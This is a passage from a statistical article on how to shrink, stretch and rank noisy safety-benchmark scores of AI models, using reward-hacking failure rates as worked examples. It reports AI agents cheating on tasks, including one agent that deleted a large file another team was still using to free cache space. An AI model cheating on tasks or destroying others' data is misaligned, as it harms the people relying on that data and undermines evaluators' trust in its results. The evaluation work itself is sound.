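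The constrained estimate's error is also never more than that of an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average for every true score. Raw failure rates are unbiased if the grader makes no mistakes. Multiplying the raw scores' distances from the mean by the factor α that gives them a variance of A changes their expected squared error from A(1 − α²)/α² to 2A(1 − α), which is smaller for every α between 0 and 1. The constrained estimate has the least error of all estimates with variance A, so it does at least as well as these rescaled scores.

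Both limits apply to the average over many models and assume that μ and A are known. The estimate for an outlier can still become less accurate, as it can with posterior means, though the pull toward the mean is weaker. GPT-5.4's score moves by half a point instead of a full one.

### Ghosh's version for a finite group

The formula with √λ matches the variance of the population from which the models come, but the true scores of five particular models may vary more or less than that. Ghosh's version is designed to match the variance of the true scores of the models in the table.

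Nobody knows that variance either, but evaluators can calculate what to expect given the data. Let k be the number of models, V the average posterior variance, and S the sum of the squared distances of the posterior means from their own average. If the uncertainty about each model is independent of the others, then

expected sum of squared distances of the true scores from their average = S + (k − 1)V

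So the posterior means are too close together in every set of data, and not only on average over many tests, as the law of total variance says. To restore the missing spread, the finite version multiplies each posterior mean's distance from the group's average by

ω = √(1 + V/(S/(k − 1)))

In the AISI data, V is 1.41 and S/(k − 1) is 3.09, so ω is 1.21. This equals 1/√λ, because the calculation estimated A from the same five scores. If A came from another source, such as earlier tests of other models, the two factors could differ.

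*Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* prints the formula with S divided by k instead of k − 1. The difference is negligible in a large group, but for five models it gives a factor of 1.25 and slightly too much spread.

### An algorithm for any shrunken scores

Earlier applications mostly combined the constraint with simple priors such as the bell curve. Jaffe and colleagues separate the two steps, so that an evaluator can shrink the scores with any empirical Bayes method and then stretch the results. Their algorithm has six steps, shown here for one benchmark with the AISI figures:

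1. Shrink every score with an empirical Bayes method. The results run from 13.1% down to 8.8%.
2. Calculate the variance of the shrunken scores, M, which is 3.09 squared points.
3. Estimate the mean of the true scores, μ, by the average observed score, 11%.
4. Estimate the variance of the true scores, A, by the same subtraction that Morris uses. This gives 4.50.
5. Calculate the stretch factor √(A/M), which is 1.21.
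6. Multiply each shrunken score's distance from μ by this factor and add μ back.

The first step doesn't require a particular correction, so it can use a curved one that pulls outliers toward the mean less than a straight line would. Stretching the resulting scores still gives them the variance estimated in step 4.

Jaffe and colleagues also prove that, as the number of units k grows, these estimates approach the ones someone who knew the prior would calculate. (A unit is whatever has a true value to estimate, here a model.) When the noise is normal and extreme true values are rare enough, the average squared distance between the two sets of estimates shrinks almost in proportion to 1/k. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error at any particular k, so it offers little reassurance that the estimates are close for a table of five or even twenty models.

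The algorithm can produce impossible values. In one application, to 324 baseball players in their first major-league season, the stretch pushed some estimates of batting performance below zero. This cannot happen in the AISI example, because each constrained estimate lies between the observed score and the average. It could happen to failure rates if models had different numbers of runs or if the evaluator used a curved correction. Jaffe and colleagues suggest adding the permitted range as another constraint.

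With several benchmarks, each model has a list of true scores, and A and M become covariance matrices, which record the variance of each benchmark's scores and how the benchmarks vary together. Stretching each benchmark separately would restore the variances but could leave the correlations between benchmarks wrong. The best correction multiplies each model's list of distances from the mean by the matrix

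T = M^(−1/2) (M^(1/2) A M^(1/2))^(1/2) M^(−1/2)

For one benchmark this reduces to √(A/M). When Jaffe and colleagues applied it to two chemical measurements on 2,000 stars, it stretched one by about 6% and the other by about 19%, and slightly changed the correlation between them. Ten benchmarks would involve 55 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from a handful of models.

### A simulation with known true values

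Nobody knows the true values behind real data, so Jaffe and colleagues used a simulation to check whether the stretched estimates have the right spread. They drew 2,500 units, each with two true values, from a population with two overlapping clusters. They added noise with a variance of 1 to each value, calculated the estimates, and repeated the procedure ten times.

They measured two kinds of error. Squared error is the average squared distance between a unit's estimate and its true values. Distribution error is the smallest average squared distance the estimates would have to move to match the population's distribution. Each method appears twice in the results, once with the true prior and once with a prior estimated from the data. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

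| Estimate | Squared error, true prior | Squared error, estimated prior | Distribution error, true prior | Distribution error, estimated prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observation (uses no prior) | 2.000 ± 0.033 | – | 0.8794 ± 0.0332 | – |
| Posterior mean | 0.462 ± 0.009 | 0.469 ± 0.007 | 0.1301 ± 0.0038 | 0.1256 ± 0.0226 |
| Variance-constrained | 0.598 ± 0.014 | 0.604 ± 0.023 | 0.0144 ± 0.0011 | 0.0435 ± 0.0124 |
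| Distribution-constrained | 0.590 ± 0.013 | 0.601 ± 0.021 | 0.0003 ± 0.0000 | 0.0144 ± 0.0062 |
| Estimated distribution alone | – | – | – | 0.0142 ± 0.0062 |

The last row estimates the population's distribution and gives no figures for individual units. Distribution-constrained estimates match the whole distribution instead of only its mean and variance.

With an estimated prior, the variance constraint raised the squared error by 29% and cut the distribution error by about two thirds. With the true prior, it cut the distribution error by almost nine tenths. The squared errors agree well with the formulas for the normal model, which predict 0.466 for the posterior mean and 0.605 for the constrained estimate when applied separately along the line joining the two clusters and at right angles to it. The increase in squared error was larger than the 9% in the AISI example because the simulated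 data were noisier, with a reliability of only about 0.26 for each measurement.

In the table, the distribution-constrained estimates have a slightly lower squared error than the variance-constrained ones. This is probably chance, because the differences are smaller than the standard errors, and the distribution-constrained estimates satisfy a stricter condition and so cannot truly do better.

The simulation was much more favourable to the method than a safety table would be. It had 2,500 units, and the researchers knew the exact noise variance and gave the fitting method the true width of the clusters. They found the same pattern in a second simulation, where they used one value per unit and varied the noise and the cluster width, but it still had 500 units. Sample size matters because the stretch depends on the variance of the observed scores. For normal data, the estimate of that variance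 has a standard error of about 3% with 2,500 units and about 32% with twenty. The simulations confirm that the method works when the variance estimate is good, but the researchers did not test it at the size of a typical table of AI models.

### Why the gaps between models come out too large

Suppose a company is choosing between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview and wants to know how far apart their true scores are. Given the data, the expected difference is the difference between their posterior means, which is 4.3 points. This is also the gap to expect if AISI ran the test again. The difference between their constrained estimates is larger, at 5.2 points.

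Stretching multiplies the gap between every pair of posterior means by 1/√λ, so in the AISI data each constrained gap is 21% larger than the expected true gap. It would be 41% larger at a reliability of 0.5, and more than twice as large at 0.2. The gap between raw scores is larger still, at 1/λ times the expected true gap, which makes it 46% too large in the AISI data.

Single scores have the same problem. Estimates are calibrated if models estimated at, say, 10% have true scores that average 10%. Posterior means are calibrated when the prior is right, but constrained estimates are not. Models with a constrained estimate of 13.6% would have true scores averaging 13.1%, and those with one of 8.3% would average 8.8%. A company that chose Claude Mythos Preview because of its constrained estimate would expect about half a percentage point less cheating than the evidence supports.

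Calibrated estimates, like posterior means, vary less than the true scores because they leave out the part of the true score that the test did not reveal. If the test has any noise, no formula can produce scores that are both calibrated and correctly spread, so an evaluator has to choose.

The group can have the right variance even though every gap is too large, because variance depends on squared gaps, and uncertainty increases the expected square of a gap without changing its expected value. For example, the posterior means of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are 0.8 points apart. But either model's true score could be well above the other's, and the expected size of the gap, whichever model is ahead, is about 1.5 points. Their constrained estimates are 1.0 point apart, which overstates how far GPT-5.6 Sol is expected to be above GPT-5.5 but understates the expected distance between them.

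Uncertainty adds the same amount, about 2.8 squared points, to the expected squared gap between every pair in the AISI data. Stretching adds more to pairs that are already far apart and less to close pairs. The total over all pairs is correct, but the constrained estimates exaggerate the distance between the extremes and understate the likely distance between neighbours.

### Reading the estimates as a group

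Defenders of constrained estimates can reply that these estimates are meant to be read as a group. Jaffe and colleagues point out that people given a set of estimates will look at them together, for instance by plotting a histogram to see where one unit stands in the population. Posterior means would mislead such readers. An evaluator could publish an estimate of the distribution next to the posterior means, but a model's posterior mean has no clear position within that distribution. Constrained estimates give each model a score that fits the spread of the group, with a modest increase in error.

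This argument is about communication, and the probability calculations do not settle it. Kubokawa and Strawderman call the constrained Bayes estimator "not a real Bayesian procedure", because it minimizes the expected error only among estimates that satisfy an added condition. Their condition concerns averages, but the remark applies equally to a condition on the variance. The data and the prior lead to the posterior mean, and the evaluator adds the condition because of what they want readers to see.

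The reply is convincing for questions about the group as a whole. In the earlier example of 100 models, about three have true scores above the 15% limit. About three constrained estimates would also exceed it, whether each model had 475 runs or only 54.

If the estimates of μ and A were good, a regulator could therefore trust the number of models estimated to be above the 15% limit, but not the list of which models they are. With 475 runs per model, only about half of the models with a constrained estimate above 15% would have a true score above 15%. With 54 runs, about one in six would. Before acting against a particular model, the regulator would need the probability that its true score exceeds the limit, which comes from the model's posterior distribution.

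Researchers already use constrained estimates to answer questions about a whole group in several fields, including multi-site education trials, epidemiology and statistics for small areas. Jaffe and colleagues apply them to stars, baseball players and marketing e-mails, not AI models. When presenting the work, they list the choice between posterior means, variance-constrained estimates and distribution-constrained estimates as a practical question that their paper does not answer. For safety scores, the posterior mean is still better for judging one model, but constrained estimates show more accurately how much the models differ.

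Even a chart of estimates with the right variance can show the wrong shape. Stretching moves each estimate away from the mean in proportion to how far it already is, so the estimates keep the shape the posterior means had. If most models rarely cheat and a few cheat very often, the true distribution has a long tail on one side, and estimates that match only its mean and variance may describe it poorly.

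## Estimates constrained to match the whole distribution

A mean and a variance completely describe a bell curve, so if the true scores follow one, variance-constrained estimates have the right distribution as well as the right spread. Failure rates often don't follow a bell curve, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100% and the models may fall into separate groups. Distribution-constrained estimates match the whole distribution of true scores, but evaluators first have to estimate that distribution, which is much harder than estimating a variance.

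### Reward-hacking rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. A model's score on the reward-hacking benchmark is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

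Gray Swan tested 20 models. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven lowest-scoring models, and at least six of those scored 4.1% or less. The table gives 12 of the 20 scores, including the highest and lowest.

| Model | Observed score | Approximate standard error | Posterior mean, percentage scale | Estimate, log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.9 points | 1.1% | 1.8% |
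| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (each) | 4.1% | 1.7 points | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.3 points | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 2.9 points | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Lowest open-weight model | 16.6% | 3.1 points | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 3.3 points | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| Highest Gemini 4 model | 19.5% | 3.3 points | 19.5% | 19.4% |
| Highest open-weight model | 44.1% | 4.2 points | 43.2% | 43.6% |
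| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 4.2 points | 49.7% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4.1 points | 61.2% | 62.1% |

The standard errors are inferred from limited information. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 points. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, which isn't a multiple of 0.8, so some scenarios must have had more runs. Faisal also gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, as it would be with 140 independent runs. The table assumes the same effective number of runs for every model.

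The 12 scores have a variance of about 435 squared points, and the average noise variance is about 9. That gives a reliability of 0.98, so shrinkage removes about 2% of a typical model's distance from the mean, leaving almost no lost spread for stretching to restore. Including the other eight scores would change these figures somewhat, but the reliability would still be very high.

The normal prior behind this calculation nevertheless fits the models badly. With a mean of 20.4% and a standard deviation of 20.7 points, it implies that 16% of models, or about three out of 20, have negative failure rates. It also implies that only about one out of 20 falls between 0 and 4.1%, where at least six actually scored.

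This matters most for the models with the lowest scores. The scores of the two GPT-6.2 models and the two Claude models at 4.1% have a variance of about 3.3, of which about 1.7 is noise. A prior fitted to these four alone would move each score roughly halfway to their average and put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 1.7%. The wide prior leaves it at 0.8%, because Grok 4.7 is so far from the rest that the scores are barely shrunk. Four models with identical true scores would differ this much about one time in eight. So the reliability of 0.98, though right for the whole table, is far too high for a buyer choosing among these four.

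### Percentages and log-odds

One remedy is to shrink the failure rates on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a failure rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 0.8% has log-odds of −4.8. Evaluators can fit a normal prior on this scale, shrink the estimates, and convert them back to rates. The converted estimates always lie between 0 and 100%.

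The prior fitted to the 12 scores has a mean of −2.0 (a rate of 12%) and a standard deviation of 1.6. Under this prior, about five models in 20 would have rates of 4.1% or less, which is much closer to the actual number.

The variance of the noise on this scale is approximately 1/(np(1 − p)), so noise is largest for rates near 0 or 100%, whereas on the percentage scale it is smallest for those rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability is therefore only 0.75, compared with 0.99 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's estimate doubles to 1.6%, close to the 1.7% from the separate calculation for the two GPT-6.2 models and the two Claude models.

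But the approximation is poor when a model has failed only once or twice, and a model with no failures has log-odds of minus infinity. The choice of scale also changes which differences count as large. Going from 0.8% to 1.6% is about as big a step in log-odds as going from 40% to 57%. Stretching the log-odds until they have the right variance does not in general give the percentages the right variance, so a regulator interested in the spread of failure rates would need to check the variance after converting back to percentages.

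### When stretching gives a negative failure rate

On the percentage scale, stretching can push low estimates below zero. A low rate has a small noise variance, so shrinkage barely moves it, but shrinkage moves high rates by a point or more. The stretch then multiplies every estimate's distance from the mean by the same factor. This moves low estimates further from the mean than shrinkage had pulled them in, so they end up below their observed scores.

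With the Gray Swan figures, the stretch factor is 1.019. It takes GPT-6.2 Astra from a posterior mean of 0.8% to 0.5%. If the noise variances were four times as large and the scores the same, the factor would be 1.073 and Astra's posterior mean 0.9%. The stretched estimate would then be

20.4 − 1.073 × (20.4 − 0.9) = −0.5%

GPT-6.2 Sol would also come out slightly negative, at −0.1%.

Jaffe and colleagues handle such cases with general-constrained estimates. An evaluator chooses any set of averages that the estimates must share with the true scores, then looks for the estimates that have the least squared error while meeting those conditions. Matching the averages of θ and θ² gives the variance-constrained estimate. Further conditions can match the fourth moment, which depends heavily on the extremes, or keep the estimates within a permitted range.

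To match the mean and variance while staying at or above zero, the best estimate has the form

estimate = max(0, a + b × posterior mean)

The evaluator adjusts a and b until the estimates have the right mean and variance. In the noisier version of the Gray Swan example, both GPT-6.2 models would get exactly 0%, and every other estimate would change by less than 0.2 points. Those zeros must be wrong, because both models cheated in at least one run. The constraint removes impossible values but adds no information about the lowest rates, which the log-odds scale handles better.

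### Estimating the distribution of true scores

Evaluators need deconvolution to find separate groups of models, because neither a log-odds scale nor a floor at zero will reveal them. Deconvolution estimates the distribution of true scores from the noisy observed ones. A common method, nonparametric maximum likelihood, assumes no particular shape for this distribution and chooses the one that makes the observed scores most probable.

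In practice, a computer can lay out a grid of possible true scores, say every tenth of a point from 0 to 100%, and give each grid point a weight. The weights add up to 1. If f(y | t) is the probability of observing the score y when the true score is t, the best weights w maximize

Σᵢ ln( Σⱼ wⱼ f(yᵢ | tⱼ) )

where i runs over the models and j over the grid points. One way to find them is to start with equal weights and use Bayes' rule to calculate, for each model, the probability that its true score is at each grid point. The average of these probabilities over all the models becomes the new set of weights. Repeating this improves the fit until the weights settle. Unlike many fitting problems, this one has no false peaks in which a search could get stuck.

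The estimated distribution is usually a handful of spikes with no weight between them, even if the true distribution is smooth. Two spikes are therefore weak evidence for two kinds of model, and some researchers use a smoothed version of the method instead. In the Gray Swan data, many of the scores are far apart compared with their noise, so most spikes would sit close to individual scores, and the estimated distribution would differ little from the scores in the table.

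### Matching the estimates to the distribution

A deconvolved distribution describes the group but does not determine where any particular model belongs in it. García Trillos and Sen (2023), in *A New Perspective On Denoising Based On Optimal Transport*, studied the estimator that places each model with the least squared error. It solves Louis's problem under the stricter condition that the estimates have the same distribution as the true scores.

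As before, the goal is to move the posterior means as little as possible until they have the required distribution. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, after the task of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort.

With a single benchmark, the best assignment keeps the models in the order of their posterior means. Suppose two models have posterior means a < b, and the values u < v are available for them. Giving u to the first and v to the second makes the total squared distance smaller than the reverse would, by 2(b − a)(v − u), so swapping any pair in the wrong order improves the assignment. The model with the i-th lowest posterior mean therefore gets the i-th quantile of the estimated distribution. For k models, a reasonable choice for this quantile is the value below which a share (i − ½)/k of the distribution lies.

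When the true scores follow a bell curve and all models have the same noise variance, this method gives the same estimates as Louis's stretch. Otherwise it moves some estimates more than others. If the prior is right, its expected squared error is at most twice that of the posterior mean. A random draw from each model's posterior would also have the correct distribution, with exactly twice the posterior mean's expected squared error, so the best rule with that distribution cannot do worse.

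### An example with two groups

Suppose deconvolving a large set of results indicates that 70% of models cheat in 2% of runs and the other 30% cheat in 30% of runs. The mean true score is then 10.4%. An evaluator tests ten models with ten runs each. Five never cheat, two cheat once, and the other three cheat two, three and four times.

A model's posterior mean is 2% plus 28 percentage points times the probability that it belongs to the high group. Bayes' rule gives a model that cheated once a 24% probability of being in that group, so its posterior mean is 8.6%. The two-group distribution implies a stretch factor of 1.13.

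| Times cheated, of 10 | Number of models | Raw score | Posterior mean | Variance-constrained | Distribution-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 26.3% | 28.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | 30.0% | 32.6% | 30% |

No model in this population has a true score of 8.6%. That posterior mean is an average over two possible scores, both far from it. *On Efficient and Scalable Computation of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (2022) also objects that posterior means need not lie near any value possible under the prior, and proposes matching the observed scores to the estimated distribution. Stretching does not help, because it leaves the two models at 8.4% and pushes others above 30%, the highest true score. The distribution-constrained estimates put seven models at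 2% and three at 30%, which matches the prior.

But these estimates also hide the uncertainty about the two models that cheated once. Each has a 24% chance of having a true cheating rate of 30%, and a buyer who saw only "2%" would have no warning. This is a serious defect in a safety table, so an evaluator who publishes such estimates should also show each model's probability of belonging to the high group.

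Matching the whole distribution also loses much more accuracy than matching only the variance. Over many models drawn from this population, the expected squared error is 77 squared points for raw scores, 36 for posterior means, 38 for variance-constrained estimates and 58 for distribution-constrained ones. Much of the increase comes from ties. About 15% of models would cheat exactly once, and putting the right share of models at 30% would require moving about a fifth of these models, chosen at random, into the high group. Two models with identical records could therefore have published estimates of 2% and 30%. Longer tests would reduce this problem.

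Jaffe and colleagues used distribution-constrained estimates on their marketing data, and the customer segments fell into the same two groups that had appeared in the deconvolved distribution. This makes the chart clearer but adds no evidence that the groups exist, because the method forces the estimates to match that distribution whether or not it is right.

### Why deconvolution needs so many models

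Noise blurs the distribution of true scores, especially its fine detail. With normal noise, a regular ripple in that distribution whose peaks are four standard errors apart keeps 29% of its height in the observed scores. If the peaks are two standard errors apart, it keeps 0.7%. To recover this second ripple, deconvolution has to magnify it about 140 times, which also magnifies the chance irregularities of the sample. Very different true distributions can therefore fit the same scores almost equally well.

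García Trillos and Sen described a procedure for real data but did not work out its accuracy. Jaffe and colleagues then proved that, with normal noise and a prior of unknown shape, distribution-constrained estimates approach their ideal values slowly because they depend on deconvolution, while variance-constrained estimates approach theirs almost as fast as an ordinary average. In classical results on deconvolution with normal noise, errors fall only as a power of 1/ln k, where k is the number of units. Going from 20 models to 400 divides 1/k by 20 but only halves 1/ln k.

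These rates describe the worst case, and a distribution with two widely separated groups is much easier to recover. In the earlier simulation with 2,500 units, distribution-constrained estimates matched the population better than variance-constrained ones did, even with an estimated prior. Gray Swan's data cover only 20 models, too few to establish whether those at 4.1% and below form one group or two. The data can distinguish a model that cheats in half its runs from one that cheats in 2%, but the raw scores already show that difference.

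When the data are counts, short tests also limit how much can be learned about the true distribution. With n runs per model, the counts determine only its first n moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ). With five runs per model, two distributions that share their first five moments produce exactly the same pattern of counts, and testing more models would not distinguish them.

### Weaker shrinkage as an alternative

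Evaluators can also try to get closer to the true distribution without deconvolving it. Liang (2025), in *Distributional Shrinkage I*, starts from Tweedie's formula, the general version of the correction that Eddington gave to astronomers. For normal noise, it expresses the posterior mean as

posterior mean = y + σ² × (slope of ln q at y)

where q is the density of the observed scores. The slope is positive below a peak and negative above it, so the formula moves scores toward places where many other scores lie. Liang replaces this with weaker corrections designed to recover the distribution.

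In the normal model, Tweedie's formula keeps a fraction λ of each score's distance from the mean, so half the correction keeps (1 + λ)/2. Keeping √λ would give the right spread. The two fractions are close when the noise is small, which is why a weaker correction can work. At λ = 0.69, the reliability of the AISI data, half the correction keeps 0.85 and the right spread requires 0.83. At λ = 0.2, the figures are 0.60 and 0.45, so half the correction would leave the scores much too spread out.

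Liang measures how closely the distribution of corrected scores matches the true distribution, comparing their densities and a broad class of averages. As the noise standard deviation σ falls, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to σ² for Tweedie's formula and to σ⁴ or σ⁶ for the new corrections. The new corrections need the level of the noise but not its distribution, and they assume nothing about the shape of the true distribution.

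The method assumes that the noise is independent of the true score. This is false for failure rates, because a model that cheats half the time has noisier scores than one that almost never cheats. The corrections also depend on the density of the observed scores, and an evaluator with 20 models would have to estimate its slope from 20 points. The guarantees assume small noise, so they apply best to long tests, where raw scores are already close to the true scores.

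## How each estimate ranks the models

Shrinking scores, stretching them or matching them to a distribution changes the distances between models. These steps can change the order only if some scores are noisier than others. In that case, the worst-ranked model can differ between two reasonable estimates.

### Why stretching cannot repair a ranking

When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking and stretching change every score's distance from the average by the same factor, so the models stay in the same order as their raw scores. Distribution-constrained estimates also keep this order, apart from ties.

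Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Invidious Comparisons*, prove more generally that when the noise is normal with the same variance for every model, ranking by the posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the probability that the true score is above a high cut-off, whatever the shape of the prior. Both quantities rise with the observed score because a higher score shifts the whole posterior upward. The two rankings also agree for failure counts when every model has the same number of independent runs, even though the noise then varies a little with the failure rate.

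Every method so far leaves AISI's five models in the same order, but that order may still be wrong. With μ and A fixed at their estimates, GPT-5.4 has a 73% chance of a higher true score than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the other neighbouring pairs, the chance that the order is right is 70%, 83% and 70%. Only the two models at the ends, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview, are almost certainly in the right order (99.5%). Stretching widens the gaps but doesn't change these probabilities, because it doesn't add information about the models the way more runs would.

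### One stretch for all models, or one for each noise level

An evaluator may give a new model a shorter test than the older models it is compared with. Shrinkage then pulls the new model's score further toward the average than the older models' scores. Jaffe and colleagues distinguish two ways of restoring the lost spread in this case.

The marginal constraint requires the estimates for all the models together to have variance A. The best solution multiplies each posterior mean's distance from μ by the same factor, so it keeps the order of the posterior means. Ghosh used this version for survey areas with different sample sizes.

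The conditional constraint requires variance A among the models at each noise level. If the true scores have the same distribution at every noise level, a model with reliability λᵢ gets the estimate

μ + √λᵢ(yᵢ − μ) = μ + √A × (yᵢ − μ)/√(A + σᵢ²)

The fraction on the right is the number of standard deviations between the model's score and the average, among models tested with the same precision. Conditional estimates therefore rank models by how unusual their scores are for a test of that length, and this ranking can differ from the order of the posterior means.

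The marginal constraint gets the total spread right by spreading precisely measured units too widely and noisily measured ones too narrowly. Jaffe and colleagues simulated 1,500 units with a true variance of 1, randomly giving each a noise variance of 0.5 or 8. The common stretch produced the wrong variance in both noise groups, while the conditional stretch got both right. By the formulas, the common stretch should give a standard deviation of about 1.3 in the low-noise group and about 0.5 in the high-noise group, when both should be 1. In a safety table, well-tested models would seem to differ too much and briefly tested ones too little.

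Getting each half right reduces accuracy somewhat, because the conditional constraint is the stricter of the two. It also depends more on the assumption that noise and true scores are unrelated. If evaluators run longer tests on models they already suspect, the well-tested models may have higher true failure rates, and a single μ and A would be wrong for both groups.

### Two models that change places twice

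Suppose the true scores in a large group of models follow a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a variance of 16 squared points. Model X scores 18% over about 92 runs, which gives a noise variance of 16. Model Y scores 15.5% over about 327 runs, which gives a noise variance of 4. X's reliability is 16/32, or 0.5, and Y's is 16/20, or 0.8.

The posterior means are 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14.0% for X and 10 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 14.4% for Y. The conditional estimates use √0.5 and √0.8 instead, which gives 15.7% for X and 14.9% for Y. The marginal estimates depend on the rest of the group, so the table assumes that half the models have X's noise variance and half have Y's.

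| Quantity | Model X | Model Y | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 18.0% | 15.5% | X |
| Posterior mean | 14.0% | 14.4% | Y |
| Marginal constrained estimate | 15.0% | 15.5% | Y |
| Conditional constrained estimate | 15.7% | 14.9% | X |
| Probability of having the higher true score of the two | 0.45 | 0.55 | Y |
| Probability that the true score exceeds 12% | 0.76 | 0.91 | Y |
| Probability that the true score exceeds 16% | 0.24 | 0.19 | X |

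Shrinkage ranks Y above X, and the conditional stretch moves X back above Y. But the probability that Y fails more often than X is still 55%. In the normal model, the AI model with the higher posterior mean is always more likely to have the higher true score, so the conditional stretch makes the pairwise ranking worse here.

But X is more likely than Y to exceed a limit of 16%. X's true score has a posterior standard deviation of 2.8 points and Y's has one of 1.8, so more of X's distribution lies far from its mean. Y is more likely to exceed any limit below about 15.1%, and X is more likely to exceed any limit above that. Which model is the greater concern therefore depends on the limit, and no single column of scores can rank the two correctly for every limit.

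A developer could also exploit the posterior mean, because a model that does badly looks better if its test was short. If X had scored the same 18% on a test as precise as Y's, its posterior mean would have been 16.4% instead of 14.0%. An evaluator can prevent this by giving every model the same number of runs, which also removes the disagreements in the table above.

### Expected ranks and triple-goal estimates

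A model's rank is uncertain in the same way as its true score, so it also has a posterior distribution. Its average is the expected rank. If rank 1 is the lowest failure rate, then

expected rank of model i = 1 + Σⱼ P(θⱼ < θᵢ | data)

where the sum runs over all the other models. For GPT-5.4 the four probabilities are 0.73, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.995, so its expected rank is 4.6. The expected ranks of the other models are 3.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.2 for GPT-5.5, 2.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.4 for Claude Mythos Preview.

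A model's expected rank is the guess at its rank with the least expected squared error, for the same reason that the posterior mean is the best guess at its true score. Like posterior means, expected ranks are spread too narrowly. The five expected ranks run from 1.4 to 4.6, although the true ranks must run from 1 to 5. An evaluator who wants whole numbers can sort the models by expected rank and number them.

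Expected ranks can disagree with posterior means when the noise is unequal. Suppose model X had scored 19% instead of 18%. Its posterior mean would be 14.5%, just above Y's 14.4%. But in a large group, X's true score would on average be higher than those of 82% of the other models, while Y's would be higher than those of 84%. A very high possible true score raises X's posterior mean in proportion to its size, but it can't raise X's rank above first.

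Shen and Louis's triple-goal estimates combine expected ranks with an estimate of the whole group. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the posterior distributions of all k models. This gives an estimate of how the group's true scores are distributed.
2. Take k evenly spaced quantiles of this average, at (i − ½)/k for i from 1 to k.
3. Give the lowest quantile to the model with the lowest expected rank, the next quantile to the next model, and so on.

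For the AISI data, the triple-goal estimates are the quantiles 8.4%, 9.8%, 11.0%, 12.2% and 13.6%. The variance-constrained estimates are 8.3%, 9.4%, 11.3%, 12.3% and 13.6%. The triple-goal estimates are more evenly spaced because averaging the posteriors fills in the chance gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their standard deviation is about 2.0 points, slightly below the 2.1 estimated for the true scores, because five quantiles leave out the ends of the distribution.

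Shen and Louis's estimates resemble the distribution-constrained estimate, but they order the models by expected rank instead of posterior mean, and they match the distribution of these particular models instead of the population the models came from. They still give every model a definite position, however weak the evidence for it.

### Picking out the worst models

A regulator with limited staff might want to investigate the worst tenth of the models on the market. Gu and Koenker treat this as a compound decision, a set of related choices judged by their combined result. They measure mistakes by the false discovery rate, the share of selected units that do not belong in the target group. The rule that finds the most true members of the top tenth ranks units by their posterior probability of belonging to it.

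Even this rule makes many mistakes. With the prior known exactly and the noise variance equal to the true variance (a reliability of 0.5), about 53% of the units it selects for the top tenth do not belong there. The error rate falls to 42% when the true variance is twice the noise variance, which gives a reliability close to that of the AISI data, and to 30% when it is five times the noise variance. In that last case, most of the mistakes are near misses, and half are within a quarter of a standard deviation of the cut-off.

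When units differ in noise, ranking by posterior mean favours the precisely measured ones, because shrinkage pulls noisier estimates further toward the average. Ranking by tail probability gives noisy units more of a chance, but the cut-off must match the values of interest. In one of Gu and Koenker's examples, 5% of the units have a true value of 5 and the rest have 0.5 or −1. Ranking by the probability of being in the top 5% found 69% of the units at 5. Ranking by the probability of being above zero found only 39%, because it placed units that were surely a little above zero ahead of units that might be far above it. A regulator concerned with failure rates over 16% should therefore not rank models by their probability of exceeding 5%.

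Tail probabilities perform only slightly better than posterior means in realistic data. Gu and Koenker simulated 10,000 teachers, using a distribution of teaching ability estimated from Los Angeles test scores, and tried to identify the weakest 5%. With the false discovery rate held at 5% and the true distribution known, selecting by tail probability identified 55% of these weakest teachers, and selecting by posterior mean identified 52%. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the figures were 66% and 65%.

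They also tried simpler rules that always selected 5% of the teachers. About 21% of the selections were wrong with posterior means from a bell-curve prior, 22% with raw scores and 47% with p-values. A p-value measures how strongly the data contradict the idea that a teacher is average, so ranking by p-value puts a slightly weak teacher with many pupils ahead of a very weak one with few. An evaluator who ranked AI models by the p-value for exceeding the average failure rate would make the same mistake.

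Gu and Koenker's real data came from 3,230 US kidney dialysis centres, which they compared by the ratio of actual to expected deaths. When they selected the worst 4% of centres by raw scores, an estimated 54% of those selected did not belong there, compared with 52% when they used either posterior means or tail probabilities. When they graded the centres again for the next three-year period, only about a third of those with the lowest grade received it again. They conclude that tail probabilities are better than posterior means when precision varies, and their results support this, but noise caused far more of the errors than the choice of ranking rule did. These results come from thousands of teachers or dialysis centres, and a table of twenty AI models would give an evaluator much less information about the prior.

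### Rank intervals for language models

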